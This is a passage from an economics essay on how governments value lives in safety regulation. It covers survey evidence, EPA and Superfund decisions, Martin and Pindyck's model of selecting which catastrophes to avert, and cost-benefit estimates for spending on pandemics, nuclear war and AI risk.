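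People disagreed about which programme should rank highest. If you value preventing a cancer death six times as much as preventing a road death, and your neighbour does the reverse, the two of you together value them equally. When Mendeloff and Kaplan combined the answers, the highest-valued programme was valued barely twice as much as the lowest. A shared budget has to serve everyone, so this twofold difference is the relevant one. Actual costs per death prevented often differed much more, by a factor of 10 or even 100.

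In late 1993, Subramanian and Cropper interviewed 1,013 American adults by telephone and asked each about up to two of six pairs of programmes. Most pairs compared a pollution rule with a public health measure. The interviewers first said that both programmes cost the same and saved the same number of lives, and asked which would be better for society. They then said that the rejected programme would save more lives than the chosen one, by a random multiple, and asked whether people would switch.

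When both programmes saved the same number of lives, between 54 and 72 per cent of people chose the environmental one. The table shows how many lives the other programme would have to save for the median person to find the two equally good.

| Programme | Alternative | Lives needed to match 100 saved by the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking education | Industrial air pollution controls | 159 |
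| Colon cancer screening | Drinking water treatment | 107 |
| Passenger airbags | Car emission controls | 83 |
| Pneumonia vaccines | Industrial air pollution controls | 162 |
| Radon control in homes | Workplace smoking ban | 206 |
| Radon control in homes | Ban on a pesticide on fruit | 213 |

Radon control cost about $650,000 per life saved. If a life saved from pesticides is worth 2.13 lives saved from radon, a society that would pay no more than that for radon control should pay up to about $1.4 million per life for pesticide bans. The bans often cost tens of millions of dollars per life saved. These are average costs, and the last homes to get radon control would cost more per life saved than the first, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

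A large minority had much stronger preferences. In three of the pairs, between 21 and 30 per cent of people still chose the pollution rule when the alternative would save 100 times as many lives. If those people controlled the budget, their preferences could explain almost any difference in cost. Subramanian and Cropper consider this explanation but find it more convincing that nobody has to weigh the two kinds of programme against each other. Legislators vote on public health spending and can see what it costs taxpayers, while agencies write pollution rules, which firms and their customers pay for.

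The exact ratios may not be reliable. People switched when the alternative saved more lives, but the share who switched did not rise steadily as the advantage grew, so they seem to have noticed which number was larger without paying much attention to how much larger it was. Many also credited pollution rules with other benefits, such as cleaner air, which are a good reason to prefer those rules but are separate from how people die.

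Existing budgets may also influence survey answers. Baron and Maxwell (1996), in *Cost of public goods affects willingness to pay for them*, found that people offered to pay more for a programme when they learned that it was expensive, or that the government had already spent a lot on it, even if they thought the benefit was the same. This should bring survey answers closer to existing spending than people's underlying values are. Even so, the ratios are far smaller than the differences in cost.

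The surveys also cast doubt on the usual explanation for expensive pollution rules, that people hate having risks imposed on them. Starr's accident records had seemed to support this explanation, but in the telephone survey, whether people were to blame for their own exposure had no detectable effect on which programme respondents chose. A risk being 10 per cent harder to avoid counted only as much as saving about 3 per cent more lives. How serious the risk seemed and how well respondents thought the programme would work mattered much more.

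Some strong preferences would justify the opposite pattern of spending. Cropper, Aydede and Portney asked more than 3,000 people to choose between programmes that would save people of different ages at different times. The median respondent valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving seven 60-year-olds, and saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years. Rules against toxic substances mostly prevent cancers that would appear decades later in older people. Judging by these answers, society should spend less per life saved on such rules than on road safety.

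### One disaster or many separate deaths

Some governments assume that people would rather have many small accidents than one large one with the same total death toll. A Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with 100 or more deaths only once in 10 million years. A tenfold increase in deaths requires a hundredfold reduction in probability, so each death in the larger accident counts about ten times as much.

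There is little evidence that the public wants to pay more per life to prevent accidents that kill many people. The economists Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes studied the question for the London Underground in the 1990s and found little reason to pay more per life just because an accident could be large. People would pay about 50 per cent more per life for safety on the Underground than on the roads, but mainly because passengers have so little control. In later Swiss experiments by Christoph Rheinberger, neither ordinary people nor hazard experts gave extra weight to larger accidents when choosing between risks with 1 to 100 possible deaths.

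Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One response would certainly leave 400 dead. The other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When the researchers described the outcomes only as deaths, 78 per cent chose the gamble, accepting a two-thirds chance of a larger disaster. When they described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Attitudes to large death tolls are a weak basis for a budget if they reverse with the wording.

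People may even value each additional life less as the number grows. *Willingness to pay for public health policies to treat illnesses*, another survey study, found that each further avoided death added less to a policy's appeal. If concern grew only with the square root of the death toll, a disaster that killed 100 million people would matter as much as 10,000 separate deaths. Hardly anyone would defend that on reflection, so the survey answers probably reflect difficulty imagining large numbers more than a considered view about disasters.

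Slovic instead thought that certain accidents cause so much alarm because people treat them as signals about what may come next. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to years of stricter regulation and public opposition because it suggested that the experts did not control the technology. The public usually learns nothing new from a bus crash that kills thirty people. Slovic's explanation could justify spending more after a revealing accident, but that justification depends little on how many people die at once.

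### What the EPA's cancer decisions implied

Surveys show what people say they would trade. The economists George Van Houtven and Maureen Cropper examined what regulators did trade in *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (1996), their study of the 324 possible rules on asbestos, pesticides and toxic air pollutants. They collected the EPA's own estimates of what each rule would cost and how many cancers it would prevent. For asbestos, their model assumes that the agency is likely to ban a product if

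(value of avoiding one cancer × cancers avoided) − cost

is greater than zero. As in McFadden's study of freeway routes, the researchers then find the value that best fits the agency's actual choices.

That value was $49 million, in 1989 dollars. Banning asbestos in one group of sheet gaskets would have avoided two cancers for $86 million, so at $49 million each the ban was worth its cost. Banning asbestos thread and yarn would have cost $159 million and avoided fewer than one cancer. The EPA banned the gaskets but not the thread and yarn. Costs and benefits alone predicted 87 per cent of the asbestos decisions, and at least 85 per cent of the decisions in each of the other groups under the best model. For pesticides, the costs and benefits included harm to wildlife and unborn children.

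The implied value of avoiding a cancer, however, depended on which law the EPA was applying and whose cancer it was.

| Decisions | Implied value of avoiding one cancer, in 1989 dollars |
|---|---|
| Asbestos products | $49 million |
| Pesticides, for workers who apply them | $51.5 million |
| Pesticides, for people who eat the food | Under $0.1 million |
| Toxic air pollutants, before a 1987 court ruling | About $15 million |
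| Toxic air pollutants, after the ruling | About $200 million |

The very low figure for food may reflect officials' disbelief in the risk estimates more than indifference to the risk. The EPA estimated, for example, that 200 Americans a year got cancer from macadamia nuts treated with one fungicide, because it assumed the nuts carried the maximum legal residue when people ate them. Officials who knew most of the residue disappears had good reason to ignore the estimate. The figure for pesticide workers is also imprecise, with a standard error of about $30 million.

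The change in 1987 is more revealing. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety" and did not mention cost, but the agency had been considering cost anyway. An environmental group sued over the standard for vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, and a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA could consider cost only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. The implied value of avoiding a cancer then rose about thirteenfold. Van Houtven and Cropper found that most of the change came from cases in which the most exposed person faced a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000. In those cases, cost no longer had a detectable effect on the EPA's decisions. In other cases, the agency continued to act as if avoiding a cancer were worth about $15 million.

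The court ruling did not make Americans care thirteen times as much about polluted air. A defender can answer that Congress had already written the public's values into the law and the court only made the EPA follow it. The new rule also has a moral basis, because it keeps the few people who live beside a smelter or chemical plant from bearing a large risk for everyone else's benefit. But if the later decisions expressed the public's values, the EPA had been ignoring those values for years. Someone who inferred the public's values from existing rules would have reached very different conclusions in 1986 and 1988.

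### Clean-ups for people who may never arrive

Officials' judgment is easier to examine in the Superfund programme, which Congress created after Love Canal, because the EPA sets clean-up targets site by site. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), Viscusi and Hamilton collected data on 130 hazardous waste sites to test whether efficiency, mistaken perceptions of risk or politics best explained the cancer risk that officials aimed to leave after clean-up.

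Politics and mistaken perceptions explained most of it. The officials' choices were consistent with both the availability heuristic and anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgment too close to its starting number. Officials also treated a risk to people living on a site the same as a risk to people who might move there. The Independent Institute, reviewing a related book by the pair, names voter turnout, legislators' voting records and environmental groups among the things that drew the EPA's attention.

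Viscusi and Hamilton also used quantile regression, which estimates a factor's effect separately for cheap and expensive cases instead of averaging across them. Political factors affected the cost per cancer avoided most strongly at the least efficient sites. Dread of toxic waste doesn't easily explain this, unless people dread it more in places with more political influence.

*The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) covers a slightly larger sample of 150 sites where the EPA made decisions in 1991 and 1992. Contamination at these sites would cause an estimated 731 cancers over thirty years, 652 of them from one site in Sunnyvale, California. The median clean-up would avoid 0.017 cancers, at $384 million per cancer avoided. The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* puts the total cost at $2.2 billion, or $3 million per cancer. This average looks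 reasonable only because of Sunnyvale. The other 149 sites accounted for 79 cancers, so if most of the money went to them, their clean-ups cost up to $28 million per cancer avoided.

People lived on only 14 of the 150 sites, but the EPA's risk assessments assumed that somebody would build houses wherever that was possible in future. In one New Hampshire case, a company fought over the last $9.3 million of a clean-up at a swamp where no children played. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year, and the extra work would have raised that to 245 days.

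Future residents matter as much as current ones. But a family with a 5 per cent chance of moving in should count for a twentieth as much as one that is certain to move in. Officials who ignore that difference have made a mistake about probability, whatever they value.

The calculations leave out some benefits. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* objects that Viscusi and Hamilton compare the full cost of cleanup with only the cancers it prevents. At old mines, which are among the most expensive sites, the main danger is often brain and nerve damage from lead. The objection is sound and probably makes the figures useless for some sites. Even if cancers were only a tenth of the benefit at the median site, though, cleanup there would cost $38 million for the equivalent of each cancer avoided.

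Congress also told the EPA in 1986 to prefer permanent solutions. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied more than 100 sites and found that the agency was willing to pay more for permanence, up to a limit. At larger sites, it would spend up to $40 million more to burn contaminated soil than to seal it in place. Some of the apparent waste therefore paid for the permanence Congress wanted.

People who live near the sites don't seem to value clean-ups nearly so highly when they are spending their own money. Viscusi and Hamilton found that houses near sites in Grand Rapids, Michigan, sold at a discount that implied a value of about $5 million per statistical life, close to the value implied by the extra pay workers require for dangerous jobs. Economists could not detect a larger rise in house prices near the first 400 Superfund sites after clean-ups than near 290 sites that had narrowly missed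 selection. House prices leave out concern for other people and for nature, but they should reflect any dread of toxic waste among neighbours who know about the site.

### How much of the spread do values explain?

Rules can differ widely in cost even if every agency stops at the same upper limit, such as the $49 million per cancer prevented that the EPA would pay for asbestos bans. People's values therefore have to explain the differences between agencies' limits, rather than the differences in cost between rules.

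Values could explain the threefold gap between the EPA's limits for asbestos and for air pollutants before 1987, since the surveys found ratios of up to about two for the public and five or six for a typical individual. They could also explain part of the tenfold gap between the asbestos limit and the roughly $5 million that workers require for job risks. But they can't account for a limit of $200 million, which is forty times what workers require, because even a sixfold preference would leave a nearly sevenfold gap. A preference for preventing cancer over car crashes also can't explain the differences among cancer rules. On this evidence, people's values account for some of the modest differences in cost and very little of the largest ones.

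### From cancer rules to catastrophes

For catastrophes, this defence supports spending more. Nuclear war and engineered plagues have almost every feature that people dread, so people should be willing to pay more than usual to prevent each expected death. *Is an ounce of prevention worth a pound of cure?*, a survey of more than 3,000 Americans, found that people valued deaths avoided through prevention about twice as much as deaths avoided through treatment, which also supports preparing early. Because dread can justify only higher spending, someone who defends a small budget for a dreaded risk has to argue that the risk is unlikely or that more money would not help.

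However, none of the surveys asked about anything close to the death of most of humanity. People who give no extra weight to an accident with 100 deaths may still think that the end of a country or a civilisation is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because nobody would be left to rebuild. The ratios from cancer surveys don't show whether people think this, and the weak evidence for aversion to large accidents shouldn't count as evidence that they don't.

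People who decide how much to spend on catastrophic risks may not repeat the specific mistakes of cancer regulators either. Superfund officials gave too much weight to future people who might never exist, while voters who decide about pandemic spending have little reason to consider future generations. Pandemic and nuclear budgets also come mostly from taxes, so legislators see more of the cost than they do with pollution rules. If Subramanian and Cropper are right about hidden costs, legislators are likely to be more careful with those budgets. AI safety rules would be more like pollution rules, because companies would pay most of the cost.

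Nobody has to compare safety programmes with one another, and the same is true of programmes for catastrophic risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* lists different legal standards and disputes about fairness among the reasons that the government seldom moves money from less effective safety programmes to more effective ones. For catastrophic risks, separate subcommittees of Congress write the budgets for vaccines, nuclear warheads and the missiles that carry them, and none has to show that its last dollar does as much good as a dollar in the others' budgets.

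## When unequal spending can be the right choice

A government that compared all its programmes for preventing catastrophes might still sensibly spend heavily on some risks and nothing on others. The best theoretical reason comes from *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015), which shows that a society may do best by carrying out only some of the available projects, even when each is worth its cost on its own. If so, showing that preventing a neglected catastrophe would pass a cost-benefit test doesn't prove that the government should spend money on it.

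### Why two good projects can be one too many

In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to strike at some future date. Each will halve people's consumption, which is everything they buy and use. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35 per cent of its consumption, both today and at that date. Welfare is the sum of −1 ÷ consumption at the two dates, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor.

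| | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

If people face two disasters that would each halve their consumption, they would give up as much as 40 per cent of it to prevent one, so preventing either is worth the 35 per cent it costs. Once one is prevented, they can expect a richer future, in which losing half their consumption would do less harm. They would then give up only 33 per cent of what they have left to prevent the other, which is less than it costs. Preventing only one is therefore best, although preventing both is still better than preventing neither.

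Economists call the threat from other disasters background risk. They can leave it out of an ordinary cost-benefit analysis only if the projects being considered are too small, even together, to change how rich a society is. If hundreds of disasters were each worth paying to prevent on its own, preventing them all could leave people with almost nothing to live on.

### The selection rule

In the full model, consumption grows steadily except when a catastrophe strikes. Each type of catastrophe strikes at random, independently of the others, and can recur. Each strike permanently reduces consumption by some fraction. Society can eliminate one type by paying a permanent tax on consumption at a rate τ. The highest rate people would accept to eliminate it is their willingness to pay, w, so eliminating it passes its own cost-benefit test if w is greater than τ.

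The model also needs a number for risk aversion, η, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists usually put it between 2 and 5. Martin and Pindyck use it to convert each project's benefit and cost into changes in welfare:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

V = (1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) ÷ [(1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …]

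where the sum and the product include only the projects in the set. Benefits add up, but costs multiply. If society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should also avert catastrophe 2 only if

B₂ ÷ K₂ > 1 + B₁.

On its own, catastrophe 2 would only need a ratio above 1. The more good the other project does, the higher this hurdle becomes.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to one large catastrophe and two identical smaller ones, with η equal to 2. Averting the large one costs a third of consumption, and people would pay half of consumption to avert it. Averting each smaller one costs 20 per cent, and people would pay 37.5 per cent. B is therefore 1 and K is 0.5 for the large catastrophe, and B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each smaller one.

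| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| Large | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Large and one smaller | 2.6 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25) | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 2.2 ÷ (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |

When η is 2, a V of 1.41 means that people are as well off as if their consumption were permanently 41 per cent higher. Each of the three projects would be worth doing on its own, but the best policy is to avert the two smaller catastrophes and accept the risk of the large one. Averting those two costs 36 per cent of consumption, slightly more than averting the large one, and does more good.

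A government that started with the best single project would choose the large catastrophe, add one smaller one and then stop at 1.39. It would have to compare every combination to be sure of finding the best set. An outsider who saw the government ignore the large catastrophe might think it had made an obvious mistake.

The result depends heavily on η. If η is 1, the projects don't interact and society should carry out every one that passes its own test, but if η is high enough, society should avert only one catastrophe.

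### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven real dangers. The table gives costs and willingness to pay as percentages of consumption, with the rule's result for two values of η.

| Catastrophe | Cost | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major pandemic | 2 | 15.9, avert | 30.9, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 3 | 8.6, avert | 14.1, avert |
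| Floods | 2 | 6.1, avert | 9.6, avert |
| Storms | 2 | 5.1, avert | 8.2, accept |
| Bioterrorism | 3 | 4.7, avert | 7.9, accept |
| Climate catastrophe | 4 | 4.8, accept | 18.0, avert |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 1.1, accept | 2.0, accept |

Every project passes its own test at both values of η, which measures risk aversion, but the rule excludes two projects at the lower value and three at the higher. Greater risk aversion favours averting a climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but very damaging, over bioterrorism, which is more frequent and much milder in the model.

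Martin and Pindyck's inputs are mostly guesses. They knew of no estimates of what it would cost to avert a pandemic, so they assumed 2 per cent. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged one probability estimate of about 50 per cent per decade with others of around 5 per cent. They left out nuclear war, which they considered much less likely, and AI isn't on their list. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) adds that practitioners had not taken up the method, perhaps because it is so hard to list every possible disaster.

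Taken at face value, though, the figures are poor support for small budgets. Under the rule, a society should avert a pandemic in both cases. With η at 2, averting the five catastrophes most worth averting is as good as a permanent 28 per cent rise in consumption, and averting all seven is as good as a 27 per cent rise. A society would therefore lose far less by doing too much than by doing nothing.

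Background risk can also strengthen the case for a project. In *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2017) calculate that, with η at 2, people would pay 3.3 per cent to avert a climate catastrophe if it were the only danger, which is less than its 4 per cent cost. With the other six dangers present, they would pay 4.8 per cent. An analyst who studied the climate alone would therefore reject a project for which people would pay more than its cost once the other risks are included.

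### Counting deaths

The 2015 model measures harm as lost consumption, which is an awkward measure for a pandemic, so Martin and Pindyck treated one that kills 3.5 per cent of people as a 17.5 per cent drop in everyone's consumption. With η at 2 and no other dangers, their formula then gives a willingness to pay of 12.5 per cent. If the pandemic counted as only a 3.5 per cent drop in consumption, the figure would be 1.9 per cent, slightly less than the assumed cost of averting it.

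Martin and Pindyck (2020) include deaths directly in the model in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*. Some catastrophes lower consumption, as a deep recession does, while others kill people and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They value a statistical life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, about the middle of published estimates. At that value, and with η at 2, an event that kills 5 per cent of the population is as bad as a 26 per cent drop in everyone's consumption.

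With η at 3, people would give up about 10 per cent of consumption to eliminate pandemics that strike every fifty years on average and kill about 4 per cent of the population. In a more pessimistic version, with such pandemics every twenty-five years and recessions that do more damage in total, they would give up 18 per cent. More than a third of each figure comes from the background risk of recessions.

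Estimates of the value of a statistical life come from small risks, and multiplying those estimates by a whole population can produce absurd totals. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge this and try valuing a life at only two or three times lifetime consumption. Willingness to pay is still 4 to 9 per cent of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that year was about $8 billion.

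Willingness to pay is the most that people would sacrifice, not the amount a government should spend. Although Martin and Pindyck gave the best reason for tolerating the neglect of some risks, they conclude that spending on pandemics should be far higher. They cite studies which found that governments could greatly reduce the risk for much less than people are willing to pay.

The simple selection rule no longer works when the model includes deaths, so a government would have to calculate welfare separately for each combination of projects. Interactions between projects can still matter. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) suggests that averting a major pandemic might crowd out a policy against extreme climate change.

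### Does the interaction matter at present spending levels?

At present spending levels, the interaction is probably too weak to explain why some risks get so little money. In *Averting Catastrophes*, an earlier version of the 2015 paper, Martin and Pindyck (2014) note that society should avert all three catastrophes in their example if the costs and benefits are small enough. Dividing every tax and willingness to pay by ten is enough, since V is then 1.050 for averting all three and 1.035 for averting only the smaller two. Even then, averting the large catastrophe would cost 3.3 per cent of consumption, far more than any government spends on pandemics or AI safety.

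In another example from the 2017 presentation, averting a deadly virus and averting nuclear terrorism each cost 5 per cent of consumption. Martin and Pindyck vary risk aversion, population growth and the value of a life. In some versions society should avert only one of the two, but in each of those the other project fails a cost-benefit test even when considered alone. Even at that enormous cost, the interaction between the projects never rules out one that would pass alone.

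Real programmes usually reduce a risk without eliminating it, which weakens the interaction further. In the 2015 model, removing a tenth of a risk brings a tenth of its benefit B. If existing programmes have removed a tenth of the pandemic risk, the hurdle for the next project rises from 1 to only 1.02 when η is 2, or to 1.20 when η is 4. A project whose benefits are several times its costs would still pass easily.

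If the first steps against every risk are very cheap and further steps cost more and more, the best policy in the model is to spend something on all of them, up to the point where the last bit of spending brings the same benefit for its cost everywhere. This is the rule of equal marginal benefit again, except that every project must meet the same higher standard. The interaction could therefore justify spending less on catastrophes in general, but not leaving a cheap opportunity unused in one field while paying for expensive ones in another.

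In the model, many small projects can crowd out a large one, but only if they are better value. Suppose society is willing to pay 2 per cent to avert each of a long list of identical small dangers, and averting each one costs 1.5 per cent. If η is 2, society should avert only 17 of them. A defender of existing budgets could point out that governments already pay for thousands of small safety measures, which together are a large project. But many existing safety rules are very poor value, and replacing the worst of them would free money for the large project.

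It would also be a coincidence if actual budgets followed the selection rule, since separate committees write them and never compare combinations of projects. And governments can spread their efforts over time. *Coping with multiple catastrophic threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2016) models a society that can reduce each danger gradually, so each year's decision is small even if the total effort over decades is large.

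### When money achieves little

Some risks deserve little money even when considered alone. Tsur and Zemel find that the best long-run policy towards a single threat may be to eliminate it, reduce it or ignore it. Ignoring it makes more sense if the damage is small, people care much less about the future than the present, or the danger fades quickly by itself.

Low tractability is a simpler reason, since spending on a terrible danger can be a bad use of money if it hardly reduces the danger. Suppose one danger causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, and an extra $10 million would reduce it by one part in 100,000. The money would prevent a tenth of a death. If a second danger causes only 100 expected deaths a year but the same money would reduce it by 5 per cent, the money would prevent five deaths, so it should go to the smaller danger. Gamma-ray bursts, which are violent explosions in space,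 are an extreme case because no known programme could prevent one.

To show that low tractability explains a real budget, a defender needs estimates of what more money would do that don't come from the budget itself. The best evidence would be records from before the decision showing that officials rejected specific programmes because they expected them to achieve little. Results from small funding increases would help too. If the explanation is right, spending should also rise when new technology makes progress easier, for example when engineers invent a cheap way to clean viruses from indoor air.

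For pandemics, the evidence is mostly against this explanation. Nobody can stop new viruses from evolving, but governments can detect outbreaks, isolate infected people and prepare to make vaccines quickly.

The risk of nuclear war is more plausibly hard to reduce with extra funding, because a few leaders decide whether to use the weapons and outside money may have little influence on them. In AI safety, a shortage of trained researchers limits how fast funding can usefully grow. That is a reason to expand gradually and train people early, but not to keep the budget small permanently.

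Low spending can also be the reason no solutions are known. If nobody has paid for research on a danger, a government can't infer that nothing would work. It should at least fund enough research to find out, unless it has good reason to expect the research to fail.

### When it pays to wait

Waiting can be the right choice if a government will soon know more and can't recover the money it spends now. Suppose a defence costs $10 billion and there is an even chance that the danger it guards against is real. Research will show whether it is in five years' time. The defence will be obsolete thirty years from now, no matter when the government builds it. Until then, if the danger is real, the defence avoids the same expected loss every year. The table shows the average net benefit, ignoring interest and the cost of the research.

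| Expected loss avoided each year if the danger is real | Build now | Wait five years, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| $3 billion | $35 billion | $32.5 billion |

Building now passes a cost-benefit test for both dangers, but waiting is better for the smaller one. Half the time, waiting saves the government from wasting $10 billion, an average saving of $5 billion. It also leaves people unprotected for five years, at an average cost of $2.5 billion for the smaller danger and $7.5 billion for the larger one. Waiting becomes less attractive if the research might not settle the question or if the danger grows in the meantime.

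This reasoning applies to expensive measures that are hard to reverse, such as a permanent ban on a technology. It doesn't apply to the research itself, because waiting is useful only if somebody is learning. It is also a poor reason to put off cheap preparations that take years, such as training specialists, since a government may need them as soon as the answer is known.

A government that is really waiting should therefore be paying for research that could change its mind. It should be able to say which measures it has postponed and what findings would lead it to act, and its spending should change when those findings arrive. Britain's AI Security Institute fits part of this description, because testing advanced models gives the government information before it commits to stricter rules. The American government's cancellation of mRNA vaccine research does not fit, unless the government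 is paying for another way to learn as much about making vaccines quickly.

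## What cost-benefit analysis says about spending more

Shulman and Thornley use cost-benefit analysis to test American spending on catastrophic risks directly. They count only American lives, and most of the benefit they find goes to people who are already alive.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley list measures the government could fund over ten years. The Biden administration's proposals against biological disasters, which included vaccine prototypes and better protective equipment, would cost about $176 billion. A network to detect new germs in rivers and wastewater would cost another $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion to reduce the risk of nuclear war and up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion.

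They assume that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least five-ninths of that amount, or about 0.055 points. Then

0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 expected lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

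$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used for the value of a statistical life in 2021. The last line discounts the benefit by 7 per cent a year, as if the government paid the full cost now and the benefit came only after ten years. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive in 2025, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only the benefit to them is counted.

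The package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. If only people alive now count, it has to cut the risk by 0.077 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1. With a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million for each life and a 3 per cent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

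They base both effects on a thought experiment rather than on studies of the individual measures. They ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That may well be true, but it is a judgment, and the result depends on it.

A commenter on an online version of Shulman and Thornley's paper objected that the package's average benefit is weak evidence that its last dollar is well spent. Suppose the more valuable half of the package supplies three quarters of the benefit. The first $200 billion then buys $485 billion of benefit, but the second $200 billion buys only $161 billion, so a government should fund only the first half. Thornley accepted the point but replied that the main calculation is deliberately cautious. If the benefit is really 20 times the cost, the second half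 is also worth far more than it costs.

The commenter also estimated that the package's ratio of benefits to costs would be about 25 times lower in Britain, which has a fifth as many people and officially values a life at much less. Even benefits of 20 times the cost would then fall below the cost. A smaller country would have to choose cheaper measures or share the cost with others.

The standard used for medical treatment is also stricter. American researchers often judge treatments by whether a year of healthy life costs less than $50,000, a threshold that dates from the 1990s. Shulman and Thornley calculate that valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000 makes the cautious version of the package worth $412 billion, which barely passes a cost-benefit test. At $50,000, the package would be worth half that and would fail the test.

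### The pandemic money and the historical record

About 94 per cent of the itemised cost is for biological risks, so the package is mostly a pandemic programme. Shulman and Thornley take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for example by causing extinction. He puts the chance over the next century at 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these figures imply a risk of about 1.85 per cent a decade. The table shows what each part of the package has to achieve to pass a cost-benefit test at $7 million a life and a 7 per cent discount rate, and the requirements differ widely.

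| Measures against | Cost over the decade | Risk in the decade, from Ord's figures | Share of that risk they must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $300 billion | 0.30% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| AI disasters | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.15% |

The nuclear row is based on a full-scale war killing at least 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sun. Scientists disagree about how severe these effects would be, but even if the war killed only a billion people, the measures would need to remove just 1.5 per cent of the risk to justify their cost.

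The pandemic measures have the hardest test to pass, though the 15 per cent threshold is too high because Ord's 3 per cent leaves out plagues that would kill billions without ending civilisation. The measures can also pass if they only make pandemics like Covid less likely. One estimate from October 2020 put Covid's total cost to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost.

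Pandemics as bad as Covid have struck about once a century, which suggests a yearly risk of 1 per cent. At that rate, the measures would have to remove about a fifth of the risk to justify their cost, and Shulman and Thornley think they easily could. The rate is uncertain, because it rests on Covid and the 1918 influenza. The measures would have to remove only a tenth of the risk if such pandemics come once in fifty years, but nearly two fifths if they come once in two hundred, which is much harder to assume. However, the $16 trillion estimate may be too low, because it assumed 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll later passed 1.2 million.

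This argument is better than the one about global catastrophes. People can accept it even if they think an engineered plague will never kill billions, and critics can use records of real outbreaks to dispute it.

### Jones's model of AI risk

AI has no such record, so an economist has to assume a probability. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a society should give up to make extinction by AI less likely. He assumes that the danger arrives once, after about ten years, and either kills everyone or passes. Until then, people can divide their income between consumption and safety, and they care only about their own lives.

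In his baseline case the risk is 1 per cent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, so

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years of GDP spent).

In the model, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625 per cent. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. The table shows how this figure changes when one assumption is changed at a time.

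| Assumption | Baseline | Lower value, and best share of GDP | Higher value, and best share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0.5%: 8.3% | 2%: 23.2% |
| Part of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20%: 5.9% | 80%: 20.8% |
| Part of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 20%: 7.2% | 80%: 12.5% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million: 8.3% | $15 million: 20.2% |
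| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5: 16.9% | 20: 10.2% |

The best budget is smaller if safety work is either less or more effective than assumed, because ineffective work is not worth much money and very effective work solves most of the problem without a large budget. If people also cared about one future generation as large as their own, the best share would rise to 29.5 per cent.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones drew them at random 10 million times. He let the risk vary from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP from zero to almost complete. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the draws. Gilson (2026), in a profile of Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 per cent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

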